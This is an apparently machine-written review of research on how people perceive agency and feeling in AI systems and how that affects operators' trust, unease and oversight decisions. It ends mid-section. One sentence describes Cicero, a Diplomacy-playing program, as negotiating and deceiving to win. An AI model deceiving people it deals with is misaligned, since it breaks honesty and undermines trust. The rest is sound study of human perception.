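# Perceived Agency and Perceived Experience in AI: How They Affect Operators' Trust, Fear and Oversight

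## Agency, experience, trust and fear: the basic distinctions

People who work with artificial intelligence often say that it knows, wants or worries. Psychologists call this mind perception, which means attributing mental capacities to another being or thing, whether or not it has them. Research separates two kinds of capacity. Agency is the perceived capacity to plan, decide, act and exercise self-control. Experience is the perceived capacity to feel and sense, for example pain, fear or pleasure, and does not mean practice or expertise here. Agency and experience provoke different reactions, which may matter a good deal when the person reacting is responsible for checking, correcting or stopping the machine.

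Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company supervises two AI systems that approve or refuse claims. Both get 10 in every 100 claims wrong, and their mistakes are equally serious, so the error rates give the handler no reason to check one system more than the other. But the vendor describes one as planning its work several steps ahead and the other as anxious about being wrong. The handler may find the planning system cleverer or more alarming, and the anxious one touching, creepy or worse at its job.

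### Competence, autonomy and experience

The distinction between agency and experience comes from a web survey reported in *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). Experience covers hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. Agency covers self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Because emotion recognition falls under agency, software that detects anger in a caller's voice shows agency on this scheme. It would show experience only if it seemed to get angry itself.

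Agency in this sense is broad, and studies often don't separate it from perceived competence, the belief that a system does its task well. The part of agency that matters most for research on fear is autonomy, which means acting on one's own goals without outside direction. A chess program can beat every human player and still have no autonomy, because it moves only when someone starts a game. A robot vacuum cleaner that starts without being told to and misses half the floor seems autonomous but not very competent. *Toward RAPS* (2024), which presents a questionnaire on how autonomous a robot seems, divides autonomy into five abilities: to sense, to plan, to act, to act with intent towards a goal, and to do so without external control, which a merely skilful machine cannot do.

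Many recent studies use the word "sentience" for experience. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the capacity to sense and feel, which is close to what Gray and colleagues meant by "experience."

Questionnaires seldom keep competence, autonomy and experience apart. The Godspeed questionnaire, a common tool in robotics, measures "perceived intelligence" with competence items such as "competent", "knowledgeable" and "sensible", according to the Human–Robot Interaction (HRI) Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024). *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) also measures "intelligence", but its items include planning, choosing and deciding, which belong to agency. Two papers can therefore both report that people trust intelligent machines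 while describing different beliefs. The HRI Scale Database's *Robotic Social Attribute Scale (RoSAS)* (2024) defines warmth by whether the other party intends to help or harm, but the warmth items include "happy", "feeling" and "emotional". The agency scale in the database's *Perceived Agency (PA) Scale* (2024) combines having goals with showing emotions and being able to host a dinner party.

| Label | Example items | Source | What the items measure |
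|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | competent, knowledgeable, sensible | HRI Scale Database | Competence |
| Intelligence | reasoning, memory, planning, deciding | Colombatto and colleagues | Competence and agency together |
| Autonomy | controlling itself, deciding its own goals | Pauketat and colleagues | Autonomy |
| Sentience | feeling pain, perceiving with senses | Pauketat and colleagues | Experience |
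| Human-likeness | natural, lifelike, conscious, moving elegantly | HRI Scale Database | Mostly looks and movement; one item on experience |
| Warmth | happy, feeling, compassionate, social | HRI Scale Database | Mostly experience, with some sociability |

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to something that is not human, and many writers also use the word loosely for human-like design that encourages this. A face or a voice may make a machine seem more competent, more autonomous and more able to feel, all at once. Colombatto and colleagues point out that this leaves several possible explanations when people trust a human-like machine more.

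### Trust, reliance and calibration

Much of the later work on trust in machines builds on Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. An agent here is anything that acts on a person's behalf, such as an autopilot, and need not have a mind. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output or leaving the system to run. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it, or may judge that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence can also change whether operators rely on a system while their trust in it stays the same.

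Colombatto and colleagues measured both trust and advice-taking. Their 410 participants judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw advice that they believed came from ChatGPT, and could then change their answers. People who said they trusted the advice more also took it more often. The correlation was strong, at 0.58 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation), but it left about two thirds of the variation in advice-taking unexplained. People who thought ChatGPT more conscious also said they trusted it more in general, yet they were no more willing to take its advice. General attitudes can be even more misleading about behaviour. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while the others caught 18.7%.

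Lee and See identify three bases of trust in automation. Performance is what the automation does, including its reliability, predictability and ability. Process is how it works, and whether the operator can understand its algorithms and finds them suited to the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as the designers intended. For the claims handler, the error rate is information about performance, and "plans several steps ahead" sounds like information about process. "Anxious about being wrong" doesn't clearly fit any of the three. The handler may take it to mean that the system has made mistakes before (performance) or that it habitually double-checks its work (process), or may respond to the supposed feeling itself. A researcher who wants to know how perceived feeling affects trust has to rule out the first two readings. Perceived autonomy complicates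 the purpose basis, because Lee and See define purpose by the designers' intent, and a machine that seems to have its own goals may seem to have departed from that intent.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. In practice, it is the match between how much the person relies on the system and how reliable it is. Overtrust leads to misuse. In Lee and See's example, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Distrust leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

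Poorly calibrated trust can make a handler miss errors that the same number of checks could have caught. Suppose each of the two insurance systems decides 100 claims a day and gets 10 wrong, 8 among 20 unusual claims and 2 among 80 routine ones. The handler has time to check 40 claims, and checking a wrong decision always reveals the error. Checking all 40 unusual claims, 20 from each system, catches 16 of the day's 20 errors. But suppose the handler overtrusts the planning system and distrusts the anxious one, and so checks 5 claims from the first and 35 from the second, still starting with the unusual ones. The 5 checks catch 2 errors on average and the 35 catch a little over 8, so the total drops to about 10.

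Knowing the overall error rate is not enough either. A handler who correctly believes that both systems err 10 times in 100, but picks the 40 claims at random, catches only 4 errors on average. This handler lacks what Lee and See call specificity, which means trust that follows the capability of a particular function, or at a particular moment. People do vary their trust by task. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 students used an AI agent for five everyday jobs. Their trust fell furthest, to 3.10 out of 5, when the agent had to email a professor, and their wish to approve its actions beforehand rose to 4.65. But trust ratings can be evidence of good calibration only when they are compared with a measure of how reliable the agent was on each job.

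### Eeriness, threat and sympathy

In a paper, a "negative" reaction to a machine may mean that people found it creepy or thought it dangerous. An "emotional" reaction can include pity.

Eeriness is a feeling of being unnerved, which researchers measure by asking people to rate what they see. The idea goes back to Masahiro Mori, who proposed in 1970 that affinity for robots grows as they become more human-like, except in an "uncanny valley" where they become unsettling. Ho and MacDorman, in *Measuring the Uncanny Valley Effect*, describe cold, eerie feelings "associated with, but not equivalent to, fear, anxiety, and disgust". Their rating scales include plain to weird and bland to uncanny, but none covers harm. The HRI Scale Database's *Uncanny Valley Effect* (2025) faults the instrument for defining its subject ambiguously and having no validity test beyond correlations among its own parts.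 A newer hypothesis, the uncanny valley of mind, holds that machines become unsettling when they seem to have human-like mental capacities, whatever they look like.

Perceived threat is the belief that AI may harm people, their resources or their standing as humans. Pauketat and colleagues measure part of it with statements such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people". Someone can agree with that calmly, even about machines that nobody finds eerie. But threat and eeriness often occur together. In *Human Emotion and the Uncanny Valley*, an analysis of emotion ratings for 16 moving figures, eeriness was associated mainly with fear, and also with shock, disgust and nervousness. Some questionnaires also mix the two reactions. The "discomfort" items of RoSAS combine "scary", "dangerous" and "aggressive" with "strange" and "awkward" in one score, so a high score could come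 from either reaction.

Sympathy is concern for the machine, as when a handler feels sorry for the anxious system. Moral consideration is the related judgement that a being's interests count in their own right. One of Pauketat and colleagues' items is "Physically damaging robots/AIs without their consent is wrong". Sympathy and threat may well affect an operator in opposite ways, since fear of a system is a reason to restrict it, while pity may make the operator hesitate to switch it off. A single score for "emotional reaction" could hide both effects.

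### Operators and oversight decisions

An operator is a person responsible for running, supervising or checking an AI system or robot. Examples include the claims handler, a pilot with the autopilot on, and an engineer who approves a coding agent's proposed changes. A person chatting with a companion app at home is a user rather than an operator. An oversight decision is an operator's choice to accept, check or override a system's output, report a problem, restrict what the system may do, or switch it off.

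The EU's AI Act contains a similar list. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to monitor its operation, interpret its output, disregard, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically on a system's output. The article lists no other psychological hazard, such as fear of the system or sympathy for it. These rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

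Few participants in this research were operators. Most were students or people recruited online. Ho and MacDorman tested their eeriness scale on 1,311 students, and Pochampally and colleagues' 20 participants all studied computer science. Colombatto and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. So did Pauketat and colleagues, and 12% of the participants in their first experiment worked with AI. Operators may respond differently from these groups. Lee and See cite a 1996 study in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did.

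### Vignette experiments and effect sizes

Much of the evidence on perceived minds comes from vignette experiments. Researchers write two or more versions of a short description that differ in one respect, randomly assign each participant to read one, and ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from the text.

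In Pauketat and colleagues' first experiment, 254 participants read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and looks things up. In one version, Corion "can turn themselves on at any time" and switches from calculations to reading about wind and heat. In the other, it "cannot turn themselves on ever" and stays off until someone needs a calculation. Everyone then read the same account of Corion's working day, rated Corion's mind and reported their own views of AI. One set of questions was a manipulation check, a test of whether the text had changed the belief it was meant to change. On a scale from 0 to 100, perceived autonomy averaged 74.74 in the autonomous version and 11.58 in the other.

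To compare results across different scales, researchers convert them to an effect size such as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how far individual answers typically fall from their group's average. Here the difference is 63.16 and the standard deviation, pooled over both groups, is about 19.8, so *d* is 3.20. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The 3.20 is therefore very large, but it shows only that people had taken in what they read. The effect on perceived harm from AI was 0.28, or about half a point on a seven-point scale. If answers follow a bell curve, a random reader of the autonomous version would give a higher harm rating than a random reader of the other version about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

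A vignette can also change more than the trait it is meant to change. The autonomous Corion abandons its assigned work, so readers may have reacted to its unreliability as well as its autonomy. The description also raised Corion's perceived sentience (*d* = 1.30), although it included nothing about feelings. Two later experiments in the series therefore varied autonomy and sentience independently, so that some participants read about a Corion that acts on its own goals but feels nothing, and others about one that feels but cannot act on its own.

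## How people rate the minds of AI systems

Researchers who vary autonomy and sentience separately in an experiment assume that people can see one in a machine without the other. Much of the support for that assumption goes back to the 2007 web survey by Gray and colleagues, which included only one robot.

### How 18 capacities became two dimensions

The survey covered 13 characters. Seven were living humans, among them a fetus, a baby, a man in a persistent vegetative state and the respondents themselves. The other six were a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and Kismet, a "sociable" robot that responds to people with gaze, facial expressions and babbling. Each respondent picked one question, such as which character is more capable of feeling pain, and answered it for all 78 possible pairs. The 2,040 respondents completed 2,399 surveys, each on one of 18 mental capacities or six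 personal judgements. Most came through links on psychology websites. Gray and colleagues report that 64% were female, 78% were white and the average age was 30.

Gray and colleagues averaged the answers to give each character one score per capacity, then checked which capacities rose and fell together across the 13 characters. If the characters that seem most capable of hunger also seem most capable of fear, a single underlying score can stand in for both. Factor analysis finds the few underlying scores, or factors, that best reproduce the original ones. It gives each capacity a loading on each factor, which works here like a correlation. Hunger loaded 0.97 on experience and 0.15 on agency, while self-control loaded 0.18 on experience and 0.97 on agency. Consciousness loaded about equally on both, at 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency.

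The two factors, experience and agency, together explained 97% of the variance in the ratings. Squaring and adding the published loadings gives about 48% for each factor after rotation, a step that redistributes the variance to make the factors easier to interpret. Gray and colleagues report a much larger share for experience (88%) than for agency (8%) because their percentages describe the factors before rotation.

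*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reports that people rated Kismet between the chimpanzee and the five-year-old girl on agency, and about level with the dead woman on experience. The two dimensions also correlated with different moral judgements. The more agency people saw in a character, the more punishment they thought it deserved for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.22 for experience). The more experience they saw in a character, the more painful they found it to imagine harming it (0.85, against 0.26 for agency).

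### One, two or three dimensions

Nobody in the 2007 survey had to think about whether fear goes with hunger, because each survey dealt with one capacity. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, argue that agency and experience therefore describe how people compare characters, and may not describe how people think a mind is put together. They showed 405 people a picture of either a beetle or a robot and asked how capable it was of 40 things, from getting hungry to doing computations. The answers fell into three groups, which they called body, heart and mind:

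- Body covered hunger, pain and fear, and also free will.
- Heart covered embarrassment, pride and guilt, along with self-restraint and telling right from wrong.
- Mind covered seeing, hearing, remembering and working toward a goal.

The same groups appeared when 431 people rated 21 entities. But when Weisman and colleagues repeated the 2007 procedure, they again found agency and experience, so the method seems to explain much of the difference in results.

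In *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, Malle (2019) also found three dimensions across several samples, but defined them differently. Affect covers bodily feelings and emotions; moral and mental regulation covers values, deliberation and planning; and reality interaction covers perceiving, remembering and communicating. Malle objects that the 2007 agency factor combines planning and self-control with memory, morality and emotion recognition, which he considers "less obviously agentic". When he asked what capacities people would want a home or military robot to have, their answers formed five dimensions.

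Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, had students rate at least 40 entities on every capacity in the study. A single dimension, running from no mind to a highly developed one, explained 80 to 85% of the variance. This conflicts with the 2007 result less than it seems to, because nearly every capacity rises together when the entities range from rocks to adult humans. In the 2007 data, too, one factor explained 88% of the variance before rotation. Tzelios and colleagues used only 11 capacities across their four studies and acknowledge that a longer list might change the structure. Culture may also matter. Willard and McNamara (2019), in *The Minds of God(s) and Humans*, found the usual two factors in American and Canadian samples but a third factor in Fiji, made up of items about social relationships.

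If people see only one dimension of mind, making the insurance company's second system sound anxious should also make it seem better at planning, and perceived feeling would have no separate effect to study. If they see three, a single agency score can combine very different ratings. Weisman and colleagues' participants readily accepted that robots can see things and sense temperatures, which are kinds of experience, but tended to deny them free will and a sense of right and wrong, which are closer to agency. A claims handler might think that a system pursues its goals relentlessly and has no self-restraint. That is a reason to watch it closely, but averaging the two ratings would suggest moderate agency.

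The two dimensions are still a reasonable way to compare one machine with another, which is what most research on AI does.

### Where AI systems fall

Ladak and colleagues asked 975 people in the United States to rate the minds of 14 AI systems and 12 other entities. The sample was nationally representative by age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant saw 13 of the entities, each with a picture and a two-sentence description, and rated them on scales from 0 to 100. Two questions on agency covered how far the entity can "make plans and work towards goals" and how far it can exercise self-control. Two more, on experience, covered physical or emotional pain and pleasure.

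Adult humans averaged 93.72 on agency, and a rock 4.01. The AI systems ranged from 21.85 for Jennie, a robotic puppy, to 39.42 for Cicero, a program that negotiates and deceives to win the board game Diplomacy. All of them ranked above the inanimate objects and below an ant. Participants also rated ants above chickens, and Cicero's score was not significantly different from a toddler's, so ranking below an ant is less dismissive than it sounds. Participants seem to have judged planning and self-control more than general cleverness, which may explain the toddler's low score.

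Experience scores were much lower and closer together, ranging from 4.86 for the Roomba vacuum cleaner to 16.87 for Jennie. An adult human scored 96.93, and even Jennie scored far below an ant. ChatGPT's score did not differ significantly from that of a rock or a hard drive.

Participants did not always attribute moral responsibility to AI systems they rated high in agency. They gave a Tesla with Full Self-Driving the highest score of any AI for moral agency, the capacity to do right or wrong. Its score of 54.58 was about the same as a chimpanzee's and well above Cicero's, perhaps because a car, unlike a board-game program, can kill someone.

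### Why surveys of AI consciousness disagree

In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) asked Americans about subjective experience in ChatGPT, meaning feelings and sensations. Of 300 respondents, 67% attributed some degree of consciousness to it, according to TrendWatching's *Study finds majority of people attribute consciousness to ChatGPT*.

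Part of the gap arises because the share of people who attribute any experience to an AI differs from the average rating they give it, so the same answers could produce both the headline about the 67% and the one about the rock. Suppose 300 people rate ChatGPT's experience from 0 to 100, and 100 of them answer 0 while the other 200 answer 10. Two thirds have attributed some experience to it, but the average rating is 6.7, only a little above what Ladak and colleagues' participants gave a vacuum cleaner.

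A yes-or-no question lowers the figure further, since someone who would answer 10 out of 100 will probably say no. In 2023, the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, run by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, defined sentience for a nationally representative US sample as the capacity to have positive and negative experiences. Ladak and colleagues report that only 10% believed ChatGPT was sentient, and 20% believed at least some existing AI was. The institute ran another wave in 2025, but *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) gives results on perceived sentience only for 2021 and 2023. Perceptions of mind in AI rose significantly between those years, and the technology has changed a great deal since, so the 2023 figures may well understate current belief.

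Ratings also depend on which capacities people are asked about. Pain and pleasure suggest a body, which ChatGPT lacks. In the 2007 data, consciousness loaded as heavily on agency as on experience, so a person might call ChatGPT conscious because it reasons well and still deny that anything could hurt it. Agency ratings also depend on the items. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, asked 529 people about mental capacities that grouped into "Thinking" and "Experience". Participants rated ChatGPT above infants and animals on thinking, but below everything except robots on experience.

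The pattern differs when people are asked whether they agree with statements about AI in general. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) recruited people at fairs, shops, campus centres and a museum. Participants' agreement averaged 4.24 for statements about AI's agency and 2.31 for statements about its experience, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is neutral.

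| Survey | What people judged | Form of the result | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladak and colleagues | ChatGPT's capacity for pain and pleasure | Average, compared with other entities | About level with a rock |
| Colombatto and Fleming | ChatGPT's subjective experience | Share attributing any degree of it | 67% |
| AIMS, 2023 | Whether ChatGPT is sentient | Share who believe it is | 10% |
| Stone | ChatGPT's thinking | Rank among other entities | Above infants and animals, below adults |
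| Banks and Li | AI's capacity for experience in general | Average from 1 to 7 | 2.31 |

These surveys also differ in sample and date, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from wording. But every survey that measured both dimensions found that people see more agency than experience in AI, which makes that ordering a safer basis for argument than any single percentage.

### What makes a machine seem to plan or feel

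*The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Hietanen, Linnunsalo and Küster in which people rated humanoid robots higher on both agency and experience when the robots had eyes. The researchers made 48 computer-generated pictures, showing each robot once with eyes and once without. The 200 adult participants saw 24 of the pictures and answered four questions about each robot on a scale from 1 to 9, including whether it could act with self-control and whether it could feel fear. The eyes made a larger difference to the ratings of child-like robots. Dolan gives no effect sizes, so the differences may be large or small.

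Another 100 people took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly someone pairs pictures with words. They were quicker to link eyes with words such as "planful" and "emotional" than with words such as "mindless" and "unfeeling". This makes it less likely that the first group was guessing what the researchers wanted to hear. However, the test measures associations rather than beliefs, and results from still pictures may not apply to a robot that moves around a warehouse.

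*AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which emotional expression and reflection on its own thinking in a chatbot's text made it seem conscious more than apparent knowledge did, though the same cue raised perceived consciousness for some people and lowered it for others. According to the review *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, phrases like "I might be wrong", emotional tone and references to a personal past can also make a chatbot seem conscious. This is a problem for designers of systems for operators. A claims handler needs to know when the system is unsure, but the most natural way of saying so in words may also make the system seem to have an inner life. A plain confidence score might avoid the problem, though that is a guess.

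Even a brief look at a chatbot's replies can change how people rate its mind. Ladak and colleagues describe an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues in which participants rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after seeing three short prompts with its replies. The effect varied with how prone people were to anthropomorphism, according to the preprint *Brief exposure increases mind perception to ChatGPT* (2023). *Attributing Mind to Large Language Models* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2026) also covers exposure and individual differences.

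Longer contact with an AI doesn't always raise people's ratings of its mind. Banks and Li had participants chat for 15 minutes with "Jackie", a companion on the app Replika. Afterwards, participants rated Jackie's experience at 2.29 on average, almost the same as the 2.31 they had given AI in general. They rated Jackie's agency at 3.92, slightly lower than the 4.24 for AI in general. The comparison is loose because one set of ratings was about a particular chatbot and the other was about AI in general. But if conversation reliably made people see feelings in a machine, a chat with an app built for companionship should probably have raised the experience rating.

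Goal-directed action mostly raises perceived agency. In Ladak and colleagues' study, the game-playing programs and the self-driving car scored higher on agency than ChatGPT. So did AgentGPT, which breaks a goal into subtasks and carries them out. The study described ChatGPT only as conversing, answering questions and providing information, so people might well rate it higher today if the description said that it also carries out tasks. Because these systems differ in many ways besides their goals, Pauketat and colleagues' Corion experiment is better evidence of cause and effect. In that experiment, self-directed action also raised perceived sentience.

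Publicity about a machine may affect how people rate its mind, even if the machine's behaviour stays the same. The experiment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) assigned 470 people to watch one of three short videos about language models or no video. The related paper *Portraying large language models as machines tools or companions* reports that presenting the models as companions raised the mental capacities people attributed to them. People gave the highest ratings to capacities of the mind, followed by those of the heart and then the body, so they rate Weisman and colleagues' three groups differently for chatbots. But Stone found no effect from varying whether a news story used human-like or computational metaphors, so a few metaphors in a news story may not be enough to change the ratings.

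### Who sees more feeling in AI

In *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, a 2025 doctoral thesis reporting eleven experiments, Jacobs found that loneliness predicted how much experience people attributed to language models, but not how much agency. The link depended on people's prior contact with the models. This finding suggests that perceived experience and perceived agency have partly different sources, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people rate minds on a single scale. It doesn't show that loneliness causes people to see feelings in language models, because Jacobs did not manipulate loneliness.

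Colombatto and Fleming found that people more familiar with ChatGPT were more likely to think it conscious. Using a system may lead people to see a mind in it, as the exposure experiment suggests, or people who already see one may enjoy using it more. Either way, operators may see more of a mind in a system than the public does, because they work with it every day. But they also see its failures, and we can learn little from these surveys about how that affects the ratings.

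In *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), about 40% of companion app users spoke of their AI as having an independent consciousness, while 27% acknowledged that it was a data-driven program. Some did both. The paper calls this a "willing suspension of disbelief", a phrase normally applied to readers of fiction. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much more feeling companion users attribute to their AI than ordinary chatbot users do.

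### Belief or a manner of speaking

When people describe an AI system as having a mind, they may sometimes be speaking figuratively, as they do when they say that a car "doesn't want to start". *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review in which users consistently attributed beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they acknowledged had none.

Unlike a questionnaire, natural conversation shows how people talk about AI when nobody has asked them to rate its mind. In *Lexical Indicators of Mind Perception in Human-AI Companionship* (2026), Jaime Banks and a different Li collected discussions of AI companions from Reddit forums and examined which words known to signal perceived agency or experience occurred alongside which topics. Only a small set of words were reasonable markers of mind perception. Some of those were linked to critical discussions of whether companions are authentic, and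 to philosophical and ethical speculation. For example, someone who writes that a companion only pretends to care is using a word about feeling while denying that the companion feels anything. Counting such words would therefore overstate how many people believe that companions have minds.

Questionnaires can also understate how much mind people perceive. Banks and Li point to a gap between people's automatic perception of a mind and what they are willing to say, which social norms influence. An engineer may tick zero because colleagues would laugh at the idea of a suffering chatbot. Questions about biology can also miss perceptions of mind. Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016), in *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, argue that people sometimes see a mind in a robot even though they would never say it can feel hungry. They used adjective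 scales instead and found dimensions of emotion and intelligence that corresponded to experience and agency.

One way to test whether people mean their ratings is to check whether the ratings predict anything else. In the Replika study, people who had attributed more experience to AI beforehand saw more potential for feeling in tune with Jackie, while those who had attributed more agency saw more potential for being inspired or bettered by it. Neither pattern should have appeared if the ratings were just noise. But these outcomes were also questionnaire answers, and a person who talks about machines in human terms may do so in all their answers.

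People's behaviour is stronger evidence of what they believe than their ratings are. In the experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, people who thought ChatGPT more conscious did not take its advice more readily. They may still have been sincere, because someone can believe that a machine has feelings and doubt its knowledge of population figures. A better test would give people a choice in which the supposed feelings matter, such as whether to switch off a system that says it is afraid.

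## Unease at machines that seem to feel

Many people may find a machine creepy if it says it is afraid. Some psychologists think machines that unsettle people do so largely because they seem to have feelings. If these psychologists are right, a vendor who calls an insurance system "anxious" may make claims handlers reluctant to use it for reasons unrelated to its error rate.

### From an eerie face to an eerie mind

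Masahiro Mori, the Japanese robotics professor who described the uncanny valley in 1970, expected people to feel sudden discomfort when robots, dolls and puppets looked almost human. He expected liking to recover for figures that closely resembled real people. In his example, someone who shakes a prosthetic hand believing it is alive gets an especially unpleasant shock on realising that it is artificial. He also thought that movement would make an uncanny figure eerier. Mori ran no studies to support the idea, as Ratajczyk (2025) points out in the doctoral thesis *Perceiving Artificial Agents*. Stein and MacDorman add in *After confronting one uncanny valley, another awaits* that he meant it as a guideline for designers, not as a scientific theory.

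Researchers still disagree about whether reactions follow Mori's curve. Ratajczyk analysed 224,544 YouTube comments on videos of 33 real robots. The more human-like a robot was overall, the more often commenters used words such as "creepy" and "scary". This trend was linear, with no drop for the most human-like robots. A valley appeared only when Ratajczyk looked at facial features separately. The overall trend may be linear only because nobody has yet built a robot that looks human enough to reverse it.

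Many explanations of the uncanny valley concern a machine's appearance, such as artificial eyes in realistic skin. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, proposed that a human-like face is unnerving because it leads people to see a mind in the machine. They argued that perceived experience causes the unease and perceived agency does not. In their words, "we are happy to have robots that do things, but not feel things".

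If a machine's apparent mind is what unsettles people, even a chatbot or a box of circuits could be uncanny if people thought it could feel. *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind* (Stein and Ohler, 2017) gave this idea its name. The word "valley" is a little misleading, because researchers have studied only the downward slope, where unease grows. Nobody knows whether people would warm to a machine whose mind seemed fully human.

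### Why apparent feeling might disturb people

Gray and Wegner's explanation has four steps:

1. People expect humans to feel and machines not to. They treat this as part of what humans and machines are, so a change of appearance doesn't alter the expectation.
2. Something about a particular machine suggests that it can feel. It might be a pair of expressive eyes or a sentence in a brochure.
3. The suggestion conflicts with the expectation.
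4. The conflict causes unease, as broken expectations do in other areas of life when people hold them deeply.

A machine that seems to plan causes no such conflict, because people already expect computers to calculate and carry out instructions. By the same reasoning, a person who seemed unable to feel should also be unnerving, because that would break an equally deep expectation about humans.

Stein and Ohler suggest instead that such machines threaten human distinctiveness. Many people believe that emotion, empathy, creativity and higher reasoning set humans apart. A machine that seems to have these abilities calls that belief into question, so people dislike it. Stein and MacDorman trace the belief to the Abrahamic religions, which place humans at the "crown of creation", and note that the threat can also be practical when machines take people's jobs. This unease is close to perceived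 threat, whereas the unease Gray and Wegner describe is closer to the shock of finding feelings where they shouldn't be.

The two explanations often predict the same result, but they differ in some cases that researchers can test. If the unease comes from a threat to human distinctiveness, a machine that plans and reasons very well should also cause it, since people are proud of their ability to reason. The unease should be stronger in people who care most about human uniqueness, and a human who can't feel should cause none, because such a person doesn't threaten human status. The explanations may also differ over time. People who hear machines talk about feelings every day may stop expecting them not to, and their surprise would then fade, but a threat to human status might grow as the machines improve.

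### A robot, a supercomputer and a man who cannot feel

Gray and Wegner ran three experiments on people recruited at subway stations and campus dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In each experiment, they measured unease by averaging participants' ratings of how "uneasy", "unnerved" and "creeped out" they felt, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely").

| Experiment | What participants saw or read about | Average unease |
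|---|---|---|
| 1 | A robot from behind, with its wiring visible | 1.32 |
| 1 | The same robot with its face visible | 1.77 |
| 2 | A computer that is just very powerful | 1.22 |
| 2 | A computer that plans ahead and has self-control | 1.36 |
| 2 | A computer that feels hunger, fear and other emotions | 3.27 |
| 3 | A normal man | 1.88 |
| 3 | A man who cannot plan or make goals | 1.98 |
| 3 | A man who cannot feel pain, pleasure or fear | 2.88 |

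The first experiment used 12 seconds of video of Kaspar, a robot from the University of Hertfordshire. People who saw its face rated it higher on experience than people who saw its wiring (1.71 against 1.30), but about the same on agency. People who attributed more experience to the robot also felt more unease, even after controlling for perceived agency, which did not itself predict unease. Gray and Wegner concluded that perceived experience explains at least part of the face's effect on unease.

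That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the face may have caused the unease and the impression of feeling separately, or people who felt uneasy may have inferred a mind to explain their unease. The experimenters also knew which video each person was watching and could have unintentionally influenced the answers. The reaction was mild, with an average rating of 1.77, closer to "not at all" than to the middle of the scale.

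The second experiment did not include a face. Forty-five people, with an average age of 19, each read one of three versions of a description of the "Delta-Cray supercomputer". Unlike in the first experiment, the experimenters did not know who had which version. The computer that could feel scored 3.27 for unease, far above the other two, although nothing suggested that it looked human. This is the best evidence in the paper that apparent feeling can cause unease by itself, because random assignment rules out the alternative explanations that the first experiment left open.

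The effect is suspiciously large, though. The gap between the feeling computer and the planning one is about 3.7 standard deviations. Emotional reactions are rarely larger than the gap of 3.2 in the Corion experiment, which showed only that people had noticed what the text said. With about 15 people reading each version, the estimate is also rough. The wording may have widened the gap too. Hunger and fear are unpleasant, and a hungry computer is a very odd idea, so readers may have reacted to misery or absurdity. Gray and Wegner themselves say that planning may have seemed harmless partly because people are used to machines that plan.

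Gray and Wegner also asked 28 other people how well words such as "hunger" and "self-control" describe typical computers and typical humans. The gap between humans and computers was about the same for feeling words as for agency words, but it should have been wider for feeling words if people think feeling is what machines lack most. Gray and Wegner suggest that people's explicit ratings differ from their deeper emotional expectations. This is possible, but it means that the first step of their explanation depends on expectations they did not measure. Ladak and colleagues' larger survey of 26 entities fits the theory better, because the highest-rated AI system scored 54 points below an adult human on agency and 80 points below on experience.

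In the third experiment, 44 people saw a picture of a man and read about his mental capacities. The man who could not feel made them more uneasy than the man who could not plan. Gray and Wegner had predicted this result on the grounds that broken expectations cause unease. It is harder to explain with the distinctiveness account, since a man without feelings is no rival to humanity. But a man who feels no fear or pain may also remind people of a psychopath, an example Gray and Wegner use, so some of the unease could be ordinary fear of a dangerous person.

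### Later experiments on described minds

Stein and Ohler tested the idea by having 92 participants watch two digital characters hold an emotional and empathic conversation in a virtual-reality chat program. Everyone watched the same recorded scene, but Stein and Ohler told some participants that people were controlling the characters and others that a computer was. They also varied whether participants were told that the characters were following a script or acting on their own.

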